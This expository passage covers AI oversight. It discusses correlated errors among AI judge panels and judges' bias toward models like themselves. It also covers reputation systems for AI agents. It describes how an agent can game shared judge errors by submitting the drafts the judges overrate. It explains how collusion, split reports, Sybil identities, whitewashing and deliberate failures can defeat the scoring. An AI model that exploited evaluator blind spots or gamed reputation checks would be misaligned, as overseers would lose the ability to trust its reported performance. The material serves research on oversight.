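*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many independent judgements a group of AI judges contains. AI judges are models that grade or classify text. The nine judges came from seven developers: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each judge classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common label among 100 human annotators.

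The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges provided 2.18 effective votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. That is higher than the 87% from Condorcet's theorem because, with three labels, the right one can win with four votes out of nine. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

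The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels or added randomness to the answers, and fell to 1.94 when the judges were asked to reason step by step. Kohli also tried two more collections of sentence pairs and a test in which judges picked the better of two chatbot answers. In these tests, the effective number was between 2.0 and 2.5, and the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, though identifying that judge requires an answer key. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and its independent equivalent.

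The effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, so ambiguity in the items doesn't fully explain the low result. Kohli deliberately included as many items with high human disagreement as with low, which meant a judge could be "wrong" by choosing a reasonable minority reading.

More judges did not help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three collections of sentence pairs and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They note that the number depends on what the panel is for. For reproducing the spread of human opinion, and not just the most common label, the same 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human annotators.

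### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

The effective number of votes depends only on how pairs of agents err, so it doesn't measure how often a whole group errs at once. Suppose three agents each err on 10% of tasks, and each pair errs together on 5%. The correlation is 0.44 for every pair and the effective number is 1.6, but all three could err together on anywhere from 0% to 5% of tasks. The table shows these two extremes.

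| Share of tasks | Never all three wrong | All three wrong whenever two are |
|---|---|---|
| A given agent is the only one wrong | 0% | 5% |
| Exactly two agents are wrong | 15% | 0% |
| All three are wrong | 0% | 5% |
| The majority is wrong | 15% | 5% |

The pairwise figures are the same in both columns. In the left column, a majority vote is worse than a single agent, but at least one agent dissents whenever the majority is wrong, so an overseer who reviews every disagreement would catch every error. In the right column, the vote is much better, but all of its errors are unanimous, so reviewing disagreements would catch none of them.

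A group's co-failure rate is the share of cases on which every member is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this rate for 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, a co-failure rate of 5.2%. No vote or other rule that selects one of the models' answers could therefore have been right on more than 94.8% of these problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted a co-failure rate of 2.3%.

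Chen's explanation is that every model fails on a few problems for a shared reason. Suppose every agent fails on 5% of tasks, and on the rest each agent errs independently 5% of the time. Two agents then fail together on 5.2% of tasks and ten agents on 5.0%, and adding more agents never brings the rate below 5%. A statistical model based on pairs of agents predicts that the rate will keep falling. In Chen's data, such a prediction was accurate for groups of two models, but for all 67 the observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted rate.

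The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The count would also include any problem with a wrong answer key, since every model would seem to fail on it. In a test on programming problems, all 18 models failed on 5 of 63, a similar result from even fewer cases.

The format of the questions greatly affected how often all the models failed together. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of the 52 models answered correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model got the same 10 wrong. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all would be wrong is less than one in a million. A low co-failure rate on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence about open-ended work. However, AI judges graded the answers to the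 questions without options, and mistakes that those judges share could have raised the count.

An overseer can estimate the co-failure rate directly by giving the whole group the same tasks and checking the results. If the agents have no joint failures on these tasks, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate, as it does for a single agent. Some joint failures will remain, so the overseer also needs to limit what the whole group can put at risk at once.

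### Why separately built systems fail on the same cases

Long before language models, some software engineers proposed that safety-critical systems should run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take a majority vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had students at two universities separately write 27 programs from one specification, then ran the programs on a million test cases. Most of the programs almost never failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, far more than expected if the programs' failures had been independent.

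Agents can fail on the same tasks even if their builders share nothing, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose every agent fails on 1% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and one task in ten is hard. Each agent then fails on 5.9% of tasks overall. If two agents' failures are otherwise independent, both fail on 2.5% of tasks, about seven times the 0.35% given by multiplying their overall failure rates.

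Shared training and data can add to this. Kohli tried to separate the causes by using human disagreement as a measure of difficulty, and found that it explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. That probably understates the role of difficulty, because the items that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for a language model.

If shared training were the main cause, models from different developers should make errors that are much more independent than those of models from the same developer. The evidence for this is weak. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared 15 models on true and false claims from five datasets. It took each model's verdict from two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The table compares its error correlations with those of Kohli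 and of Chen, who measured them in a smaller pool of 15 models.

| Test | Same model family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, simpler probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In every row, errors correlate less across families than within them, but the difference is usually small. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). Keeping only the most accurate judge from each developer reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93.

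Copies of one model are a more extreme case. When Chen repeatedly sampled the best model's answers to the same questions, the correlation between errors was 0.80. At that level, any number of copies provides at most 1.25 effective votes, and shared updates or memory could make a fleet's errors more correlated over time. The correlation depends heavily on the task. Voting among copies worked in the Towers of Hanoi experiment because most errors there were random slips that did not recur on the same move, but voting cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

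### Judges that favour models like themselves

Shared mistakes also bias an agent that checks another's work. If a judge holds the same false belief as the agent it grades, it will accept the agent's false answer.

Researchers had already found that AI judges overrate their own output, and some public rankings therefore leave out the judge's own model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) showed that this is not enough, because judges also give higher marks to models similar to themselves. They had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. They measured similarity by how much each judge and model agreed on multiple-choice versions of the questions, beyond the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, they found a correlation between similarity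 and marks of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 41% and Llama's was 51%. Both the ranking and the level of the marks are concerns, because the judge reversed the models' multiple-choice order and gave both far more credit than their multiple-choice results would suggest.

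"Favouring" may be too strong a word for some of this, because a judge that can't answer the question itself would produce the same pattern as one biased towards a familiar style. The study is also correlational, and showing causation would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Either way, a judge's marks give an overseer weaker evidence about agents similar to the judge than about dissimilar ones.

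Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both of their benchmarks, mistakes overlapped more in the more capable groups, even after adjusting for accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend doesn't arise mainly because strong models get only the hardest questions wrong. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study cannot show whether the trend has continued. If it has, more capable agents make fewer mistakes, but other agents miss a larger share of the mistakes they do make.

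### Can an overseer detect shared errors?

Disagreement between agents shows an overseer where to look for errors, but errors that every agent shares produce no disagreement. If five judges all give a report 8 points out of 10, the report may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 while every judge overrates it by 3. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this argument to prove that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all of them. To detect one, the overseer needs an outside check or some further assumption about the errors.

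The problem gets worse when agents select their work to please the judges. An agent that writes many drafts and submits the one with the highest average score will tend to pick a draft that the judges overrate, because averaging removes errors that differ between judges but keeps the ones they share. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the upper bound on the expected overrating grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of drafts, so going from 10 drafts to 1,000 raises the bound by 73%.

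An outside check has errors of its own. If the overseer compares five judges with one human reviewer, every mistake by the reviewer looks like a mistake that all five judges share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two checks whose errors are independent, such as an exact test of the result and a judge from outside the panel, and counting only the errors that both checks find.

Logic can sometimes serve as the outside check. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models accept both, they must share an error, which can be detected without an answer key. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone established lower bounds of 2% to 11%. The method misses cases where both models accept the false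 claim and reject the true one, so models that rarely contradict themselves can still share many undetected errors.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors from the two models' internal activity. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious about 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, where guessing would give 50%. On new datasets, this fell to between 64% and 66%. The detector did just as well when it used activity from only the better of the two models. A probe trained to tell true claims from false ones did better, at 90%, which suggests that the best way to find errors that two weak checkers share is to use a stronger checker.

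### When diversity helps

The results of Gorbett and colleagues also help with choosing a second checker. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, which is about the effect of using a checker from a different model family, reduces this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 7% reduces it to 2.8%. So a different checker is worth having, but not if it is much less accurate. In the data, pairing checkers from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

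Chen's results on voting are consistent with this. Across all 455 possible trios from the pool of 15 models, a majority vote on the harder questions was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Diversity helped when the models were about equally accurate: on the same questions, votes among three different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than votes among three answers from the best model. This advantage appeared in all 60 splits of the data, ranging from 1 to 5 points. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

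These findings suggest choosing agents for diversity as well as accuracy. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two of them. In all eight cases they tried, some replacement made the panel more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate but duplicated one another, while the replacements ranked between 15th and last. Because the panels were chosen and scored on the same items, the gains may be smaller on new ones.

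That method needs an answer key for the task. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, developed a method that works without one. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Answers with a similar structure compress better as a pair. They then subtracted the part of the effect that came from the answers' length and mix of characters. Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the relationship was modest (an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning). Groups of five models selected with this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable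 groups. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once structure was held fixed.

Removing one wrong answer in ten is a useful but small improvement, and it may be close to the most anyone can get by rearranging today's models. Giving agents different evidence might achieve more. In the forged-documents experiments, agents that combined other agents' reports stopped repeating the planted error once they also received the original source. In the fraud example, the overseer could have one agent study the account's history and the other confirm the invoice with the supplier. Two reports of 80% would then come much closer to justifying 94%, even if both agents were copies of one model, as long as they did not misread their separate evidence in the same way.

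## How do reputation systems combine reports about many agents?

An overseer with only a few jobs cannot build a long record for every agent it might use. But in a marketplace, other customers have used the same agents, and a reputation system combines their reports into a score for each agent. Online auctions and file-sharing networks adopted such systems around 2000, and developers now apply them to AI agents. The systems differ mainly in how much weight they give each report.

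### Totals, averages and the Beta system

The auction site eBay added up its users' ratings. A sum favors agents with many reports, so an agent with 1,200 good reports and 200 bad ones scores 1,000, twice as much as an agent with 500 good reports and no bad ones. An average avoids this, but it ranks an agent with a single good report above one with 98 good reports out of 100.

Neither method helps if the reports carry little information. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that eBay's ratings were overwhelmingly positive and that buyers and sellers tended to rate each other as they had been rated. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that scores on ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents, also bunch near the top of the scale. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) used an AI judge to grade three comments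 from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and found almost no correlation (0.03) between an agent's average grade and its upvotes. An average of three grades is noisy, but noise alone is unlikely to hide a strong correlation.

The Beta reputation system of Jøsang and Ismail extends the single-agent Beta estimate to many reporters by adding up their counts of successes, r, and failures, s. An agent's score is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). An agent with one good report and no bad ones gets 67%, and an agent with 98 good reports out of 100 gets 97%, so the agent with the longer record ranks higher, as it should. Adding the counts assumes that the reports are independent, so if three customers pass on the same complaint, the system records three failures.

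Jøsang and Ismail also give a report less weight when the reporter's own reputation is weak. Their rule splits a record of r successes and s failures into three shares, where belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). It then multiplies the belief and disbelief in a report by the belief in the reporter and assigns the rest to uncertainty. Finally, it converts the shares back into counts (successes are twice the belief divided by the uncertainty).

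Suppose a reporter with 98 successes and 2 failures reports that another agent has 20 successes and no failures. Belief in the reporter is 98/102, or 0.961, and belief in the report is 20/22, or 0.909. Their product is 0.873, which leaves 0.127 for uncertainty, so the 20 successes count as 13.8. The table shows the results for three reporters, both when each sends the 20 successes in one report and when each sends them as 20 separate reports.

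| Reporter's own record | One report of 20 successes counts as | Agent's score | Twenty reports of one success count as | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 successes, 2 failures | 13.8 | 94% | 18.8 | 95% |
| 49 successes, 49 failures | 1.6 | 72% | 7.8 | 90% |
| No record | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The last two columns show that a mediocre reporter gains a lot of influence by splitting up its report. Jøsang and Ismail's worked example discounts reports one at a time, which allows this. An overseer using this rule should therefore add up each reporter's counts before discounting them.

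The rule also assumes that an agent good at its job is good at judging others. For that reason, Klos and La Poutré leave the discount out of their system in *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback* (2004). TRAVOS, a later variant described in *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020), discounts each witness's reports according to how inaccurate its past reports seem to have been. Another variant excludes reporters who disagree too much with the majority. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) points out that this removes the honest reporters whenever most reporters are dishonest.

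None of these corrections deals with an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two had good ratings, partly from rating each other and partly from earlier honest sales. The Beta system can give more weight to reports about valuable transactions, so that many small deals do not produce a high score, but this helps only if some of the past deals were large.

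### EigenTrust

In the Beta system, a reporter's standing depends on reports from others, whose standing depends on further reports. EigenTrust calculates everyone's standing at once. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina introduced it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003) for file-sharing networks, where some members sent out fake or damaged files.

Each member first scores every other member by subtracting the number of bad experiences it has had with that member from the number of good ones, and it sets negative scores to zero. It then divides each score by the sum of its scores, so that it has one unit of trust to distribute. Without this division, a dishonest member could give its friends arbitrarily high scores.

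For example, in a group of three agents, A has had 6 more good dealings than bad with B and 2 more with C, so it gives 75% of its trust to B and 25% to C. B has had 5 more good dealings than bad with each of the others, so it splits its trust equally between them. C has had 4 more good dealings than bad with A but 3 more bad than good with B, so it gives all its trust to A.

Each agent starts with a third of the total score. In each round, every agent passes on its current score in those proportions, and its new score is the sum of what it receives. A's new score is half of B's old score plus all of C's.

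| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Final | 42.1% | 31.6% | 26.3% |

The final scores are a fixed point, meaning another round would leave them unchanged. They are the principal eigenvector of the table of trust shares, which is where EigenTrust gets its name.

The scores always add up to 100%, so A's 42.1% isn't a probability of success, and three excellent agents can get the same scores as three poor ones. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method treats a bad experience like no experience. C would give B no trust whether their dealings had gone badly or they had never interacted.

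This basic version has a serious weakness. Suppose two more agents, D and E, trust only each other, and C gives D a fifth of its trust after a few good dealings. In every round, some trust flows from C to D and none comes back, so D and E eventually hold all the trust.

To prevent this, EigenTrust sends a fixed share of all trust back to a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's designers, in every round. If A is pre-trusted and the share is 20%, D and E end up with about 15% of the trust between them instead of 100%. If C had never trusted D, D and E would have none. The protection depends on choosing the right members, because a pre-trusted colluder would receive trust in every round and pass it to its partners.

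Kamvar and colleagues tested the method in simulations of small networks with 3 pre-trusted members. Honest members sent a bad file 5% of the time by mistake. When 40% of members were malicious ones who always sent bad files and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were bad without the method and about 10% with it. Without pre-trusted members, the malicious members sharply raised their scores by vouching for one another.

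Attackers did better when they also sent some good files. Those who sent good files half the time made 28% of all downloads bad. In other groups, some members sent only good files and passed the trust they earned to partners who sent bad ones. These groups had to provide about 400 good downloads to achieve 5,000 bad ones, while attackers who each sent both kinds of file had to provide more than 1,000 good downloads to achieve the same number.

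The simulations included networks in which up to 70% of members were malicious, but they assumed that the network calculated the scores correctly. In the real design, the members calculate the scores, and Kamvar and colleagues say that a coordinated group with over 40% of the members could influence the result. They also say that EigenTrust does not address a member who sends a virus once in every hundred files. Such a member still earns a net score of 98 per hundred files (99 good minus one bad), which is fine if the failures are broken songs but not if one failure can destroy a company's data.

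*EigenBench* (2025) has since used the method to combine AI models' opinions of one another and compare the models' values. It starts from equal trust in every model, with no pre-trusted judge or other outside check on the result, so a bias that most of the models share would pass into the scores.

### One score for agents with many skills

EigenTrust and the basic Beta system give each agent a single score, but an agent may be good at debugging and poor at security audits. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studied whether a separate score for each skill gives better results. It used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. The best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments or music. Agents completed 48.8% of tasks when every task went to the best agent overall,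 and 54.2% when each task went to the best agent for its app.

That gain of 5.4 points is probably too high. The comparison uses the same runs to pick the best agent for each app and to score it, so the gain cannot be negative and luck adds to it. On a continuous score, the gain was 6 to 9 points in subsets with 9 to 12 runs per agent and app, 4 points with 24 runs, and 1 point on a harder set of tasks with about 48 runs. Xia and Wang attribute the differences to how strongly the skills are correlated, but the gain from luck would also shrink with more runs.

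Scoring each skill separately requires more data. If an agent has a perfect record over 100 tasks spread evenly over seven skills, the rule of three bounds its overall failure rate at 3%, but the bound for any single skill is about 20%. One remedy is to count evidence from related skills at a reduced weight. Suppose an agent succeeded in 4 of 5 payment tasks and 45 of 50 bill-splitting tasks, and each bill-splitting task counts as a tenth of a payment task. The payment score is then (4 + 4.5)/(5 + 5), or 85%.

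In a simulation with 12 agents and 4 skills, Xia and Wang measured how far the chosen agent's true ability fell short of the best agent's. When the agents differed a lot and had one run per skill, borrowing reduced the average shortfall from 0.176 to 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage disappeared as the number of runs grew. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing made the choice slightly worse.

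Borrowing also lets an agent use success at an easy skill to get work that it can't do. Suppose an attacker has never tried a phone task but has completed one note-taking task. Its phone score is (0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1), or 100%. The weight of 0.1 cancels out, so a smaller weight would give the same score. When Xia and Wang added such an attacker to the AppWorld data, it was assigned all the phone tasks, and the shortfall on them rose from 0 to 0.94.

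The attack takes so little effort partly because the scoring formula has no prior. If the formula added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as the Beta system does, the attacker would score 1.1/2.1, or 52%, and would need 80 note-taking successes to reach 90%. Limiting how many easy tasks count would then make a difference, although Xia and Wang rightly find that it makes none under their formula.

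Their own defence lets an agent borrow evidence for a skill only after it has tried that skill at least once. This stopped the attack completely. An attacker could get around the defence by failing one phone task on purpose, but it then needed 64 note-taking successes to win, and after two deliberate failures even 64 were not enough. The attack figures don't measure the harm to honest agents. An honest agent that is new to a skill gets no credit for related experience, although borrowing is most useful when direct evidence is scarce.

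*AgentReputation*, a proposal by Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), gives each agent a separate record, or card, for each kind of task, so results from one kind don't count towards another. Each card also shows how rigorously the results were checked. In their example, a customer needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has a 92% success rate on 500 debugging tasks and has done 10 security tasks, all checked by automated scanners. Another has done only 50 debugging tasks but has an 85% success rate on 30 security audits that experts reviewed. The second agent has the stronger security card, although a single score would probably rank the first agent higher.

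Chishti and colleagues propose a design and report no experiments. The choice in the example seems right, but 30 audits are not many. With a uniform prior, an 85% success rate over 30 audits is consistent with a true rate from about 68% to 94%. Under the proposal, the cards would also determine what an agent may access and how much money it must deposit as security. The proposal leaves open how to measure the strength of a check and how newcomers should earn their first work.

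### When only the group's result is visible

All these methods assume that someone can say how each agent did. In many teams, an overseer sees only whether the whole job succeeded.

Suppose two agents always work together, a job needs both of them to succeed, and their failures are independent. The team succeeds 72% of the time. One agent could be 90% reliable and the other 80%, or the other way round, or one could be perfect and the other 72% reliable. All these pairs give the same success rate, so no number of further jobs together can show which one is correct.

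Changing the teams can help separate each agent's reliability from its teammates'. Suppose A and B together succeed 72% of the time, A and C 63%, and B and C 56%. Multiplying the first two rates and dividing by the third gives the square of A's reliability: 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81. A is therefore 90% reliable, which makes B 80% reliable and C 70%.

This doesn't work if agents swap partners but never roles. Suppose every team has one planner and one coder. If the two planners are 90% and 45% reliable and the two coders are 80% and 40% reliable, the four possible teams succeed 72%, 36%, 36% and 18% of the time. The team success rates are the same if the planners are 80% and 40% reliable and the coders are 90% and 45% reliable. The overseer can tell which planner is better, but not whether the planners or the coders are the weaker part of the system. To find out, it has to check some plans directly.

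When agents tend to fail on the same jobs, the calculation overestimates their reliability, even if the teams rotate fully. For example, if three agents are each 80% reliable and fail independently, every pair should succeed 64% of the time. If their failures overlap, every pair might succeed 72% of the time, and the calculation would then put each agent at 85%.

Klos and La Poutré built a reputation system for agents that learn afterwards what fraction of their report was right, but not which parts. In their simulation, 50 agents stand in a ring, and each has to report the values, 0 or 1, of several nearby features. An agent can ask its neighbours about features it can't see.

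The agent divides credit among its neighbours using the fraction of its values that were right. If two of its three values were right, every neighbour whose value it used gets two thirds of a success and one third of a failure. Neighbours who gave the opposite value get one third of a success and two thirds of a failure. In any one round, this may reward a neighbour who was wrong. The hope is that a neighbour who often gives bad values will contribute to worse reports on average, so its score will fall over time.

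It worked well in a stable environment. Agents that had to report three features but could see only one got 67% right alone, as expected if they guessed the other two. Connecting them to their immediate neighbours raised this to about 95%. Adding more connections lowered accuracy, because conflicting values made it harder to work out who deserved the credit. When agents kept sending each other their latest revised opinions, performance collapsed, because each agent was judging sources that kept changing. Performance also fell when the environment changed and the agents relied on old observations.

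These agents were honest and only sometimes mistaken, so the simulation did not test deliberate deception. The rule also gives two neighbours the same credit if they always give the same value, no matter how much data it has. To distinguish them, an overseer must sometimes use one without the other or check their work separately.

### Reputation as voting weight

Reputation can also decide how much each agent's answer counts in a vote. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in debates, where several AI agents answer the same question, may discuss it, and then combine their answers. The overseer can see every answer but usually doesn't know which are right, so it has no verified successes and failures to add up.

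MiniRep estimates the quality of an answer from its agreement with the other answers and from the output of a small language model trained to spot mistakes. It also checks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees. These estimates affect both the current vote and the agent's long-term reputation, so an agent with an excellent history can still lose influence when it submits a suspicious answer.

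The experiments used ten agents on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. In the attacked runs, three of the agents were malicious. Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including an equal vote and adapted versions of Beta and EigenTrust. The table shows the average score in percent for MiniRep and for whichever other method did best.

| Task and measure | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
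|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 59.3 (equal vote) | 66.8 | 54.4 (Beta) | 62.0 |
| Programming, tasks solved | 79.5 (equal vote) | 77.8 | 77.9 (EigenTrust) | 78.2 |
| Emotion labels, exact match | 21.5 (Beta) | 21.8 | 19.6 (Beta) | 21.2 |
| Emotion labels, partial credit | 36.4 (equal vote) | 34.4 | 34.9 (Beta) | 33.9 |

MiniRep had a clear advantage only in mathematics, where it beat every other method in 84 of 112 attack conditions. Without an attack, an equal vote did better than both Beta and EigenTrust on three of the four measures. Under attack, the best method other than MiniRep was always Beta or EigenTrust. In this experiment, weighting votes by past performance mainly protected against bad agents and did little to improve the judgement of honest ones.

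The comparison favours MiniRep in some ways. MiniRep could examine the current answers before the vote, while the other reputation systems relied on history. It could flag at most 30% of the agents, exactly the share that was malicious. The version of EigenTrust tested had no ratings between agents, so every agent was treated as giving the same set of ratings, and no agents were chosen in advance as trusted. Under those conditions, EigenTrust reduces to a simple ranking by past results. The main experiments also left out the discussion stage, so they tested only voting.

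When a reputation system treats agreement as evidence of quality, agents that share a mistake confirm one another and all gain reputation. MiniRep reduces this problem by counting copies of one model as a single source when it measures agreement. It also limits their combined voting weight, so three equally weighted copies together get at most 1.11 times the weight of one. At the error correlation of 0.80 that Chen measured, three copies would provide 1.15 effective votes, which is close to that limit. But the limit grows with the square root of the number of copies. A hundred copies could get 2.35 times the weight of one, although they would provide only 1.25 effective votes at the same correlation. Grouping by model also doesn't correct for errors that different models share.

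### Choosing agents without knowing how they fail together

Reputation is most useful for choosing between agents, and AI models can make that choice themselves from a track record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models saw the history of four peers and had to identify the most reliable one. On one set of exam questions, most models chose correctly over 90% of the time. On a harder set, strong models stayed above 85%, while two small models scored 40% to 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

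An overseer can't tell from individual scores how well five good agents will perform as a group. Suppose five agents each did the same 100 jobs and failed on 5. They may all have failed on the same 5 jobs, or on 25 different ones. A majority vote would have been wrong on 5 jobs in the first case and on none in the second. The average, the Beta score and EigenTrust can't distinguish these cases, because all three start from totals, which are the same in both. Separate scores for each skill wouldn't help if all the jobs needed the same skill. Selecting by score can even make joint failure more likely, since the highest-scoring agents may duplicate one another, as some of Li and colleagues' most accurate judges did.

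The missing information is which agents failed on which jobs. AgentReputation's proposed log would record the task with each outcome, so an overseer could count joint failures when several agents had done the same task. Customers in a marketplace don't usually pay several agents to do the same job, so an overseer that plans to rely on a group would have to commission some duplicate work itself.

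## What happens when one party runs many identities?

An overseer who pays five agents to do the same job expects five results to compare. If one operator runs all five under different names, the overseer may be paying for the same result five times. Douceur described this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for networks that kept copies of a file on several strangers' computers, so that no single stranger could lose it. In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many identities to be counted as many parties. Reputation systems are vulnerable to this because one party can pose as many customers and praise an agent. They are also vulnerable to whitewashing, in which a party drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one.

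### Why strangers are hard to count

Douceur argued that without a trusted authority to tie each identity to one party, nobody in a large network can reliably tell whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties. In his model, participants know one another only through the messages they exchange. Two strangers can then prove that they are separate parties only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two puzzles within an hour when each takes an ordinary laptop the full hour.

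An operator with the computing power of 1,000 laptops can pass this test as 1,000 participants. One laptop can pass 24 tests in a day if they happen at different times. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help much. If ten members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker with ten accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes. And if 1,000 honest members don't coordinate their tests, an attacker with one laptop can present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100 identities.

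A network can rule out one party posing as many only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every identity at the same moment, and the number of identities that must vouch for a newcomer exceeds the number of dishonest parties. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network, and they look no more realistic when some participants own data centres.

The result leaves two options. One is to rely on an authority, which may already exist without anyone having planned it. A system that recognises computers by their internet addresses, for instance, relies on the organisations that hand out addresses. The other is to stop trying to count strangers and design a system in which extra identities bring no advantage.

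### Free names make newcomers suspect

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied whitewashing. One of their examples is a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When members found her out, she moved to another group, and then another.

In the Beta reputation system, an agent with a bad record can raise its score by changing its name. An agent with 10 successes and 30 failures scores 26%, for example, while a newcomer scores 50%. This incentive disappears only if newcomers start no higher than the worst agent that might want to return. Where new names are easy to get, it therefore matters less than it seems that EigenTrust treats a bad record like no record, since any agent could erase its bad record by taking a new name.

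Friedman and Resnick used a simple game to study what happens when players can change their names. In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see each name's history. If names are permanent, players can punish a cheat in the next round, which is enough to keep everyone honest as long as most players expect to stay in the game. If players can change names at will, a player can cheat, take a new name and cheat again, earning 2 every time.

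One remedy is to require dues from newcomers, who in this game must let established players cheat them once. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, newcomers replace them, and newcomers cooperate with each other. An established player then gains 1.1 points a round on average, and a newcomer loses 0.8. Cheating another established player brings in 1 extra point now, but starting again under a new name means scoring 1.9 points less in the next round. After allowing for the chance that the player would have left anyway, the expected loss is 1.71 points, so the player does better by not cheating.

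In this example, the dues reduce the group's total earnings by 9%. Newcomers meet established players in 18% of meetings, and each of those meetings produces 1 point in total where cooperation would have produced 2. The newcomers bear the whole loss, although nearly all of them are honest, and the established players earn slightly more.

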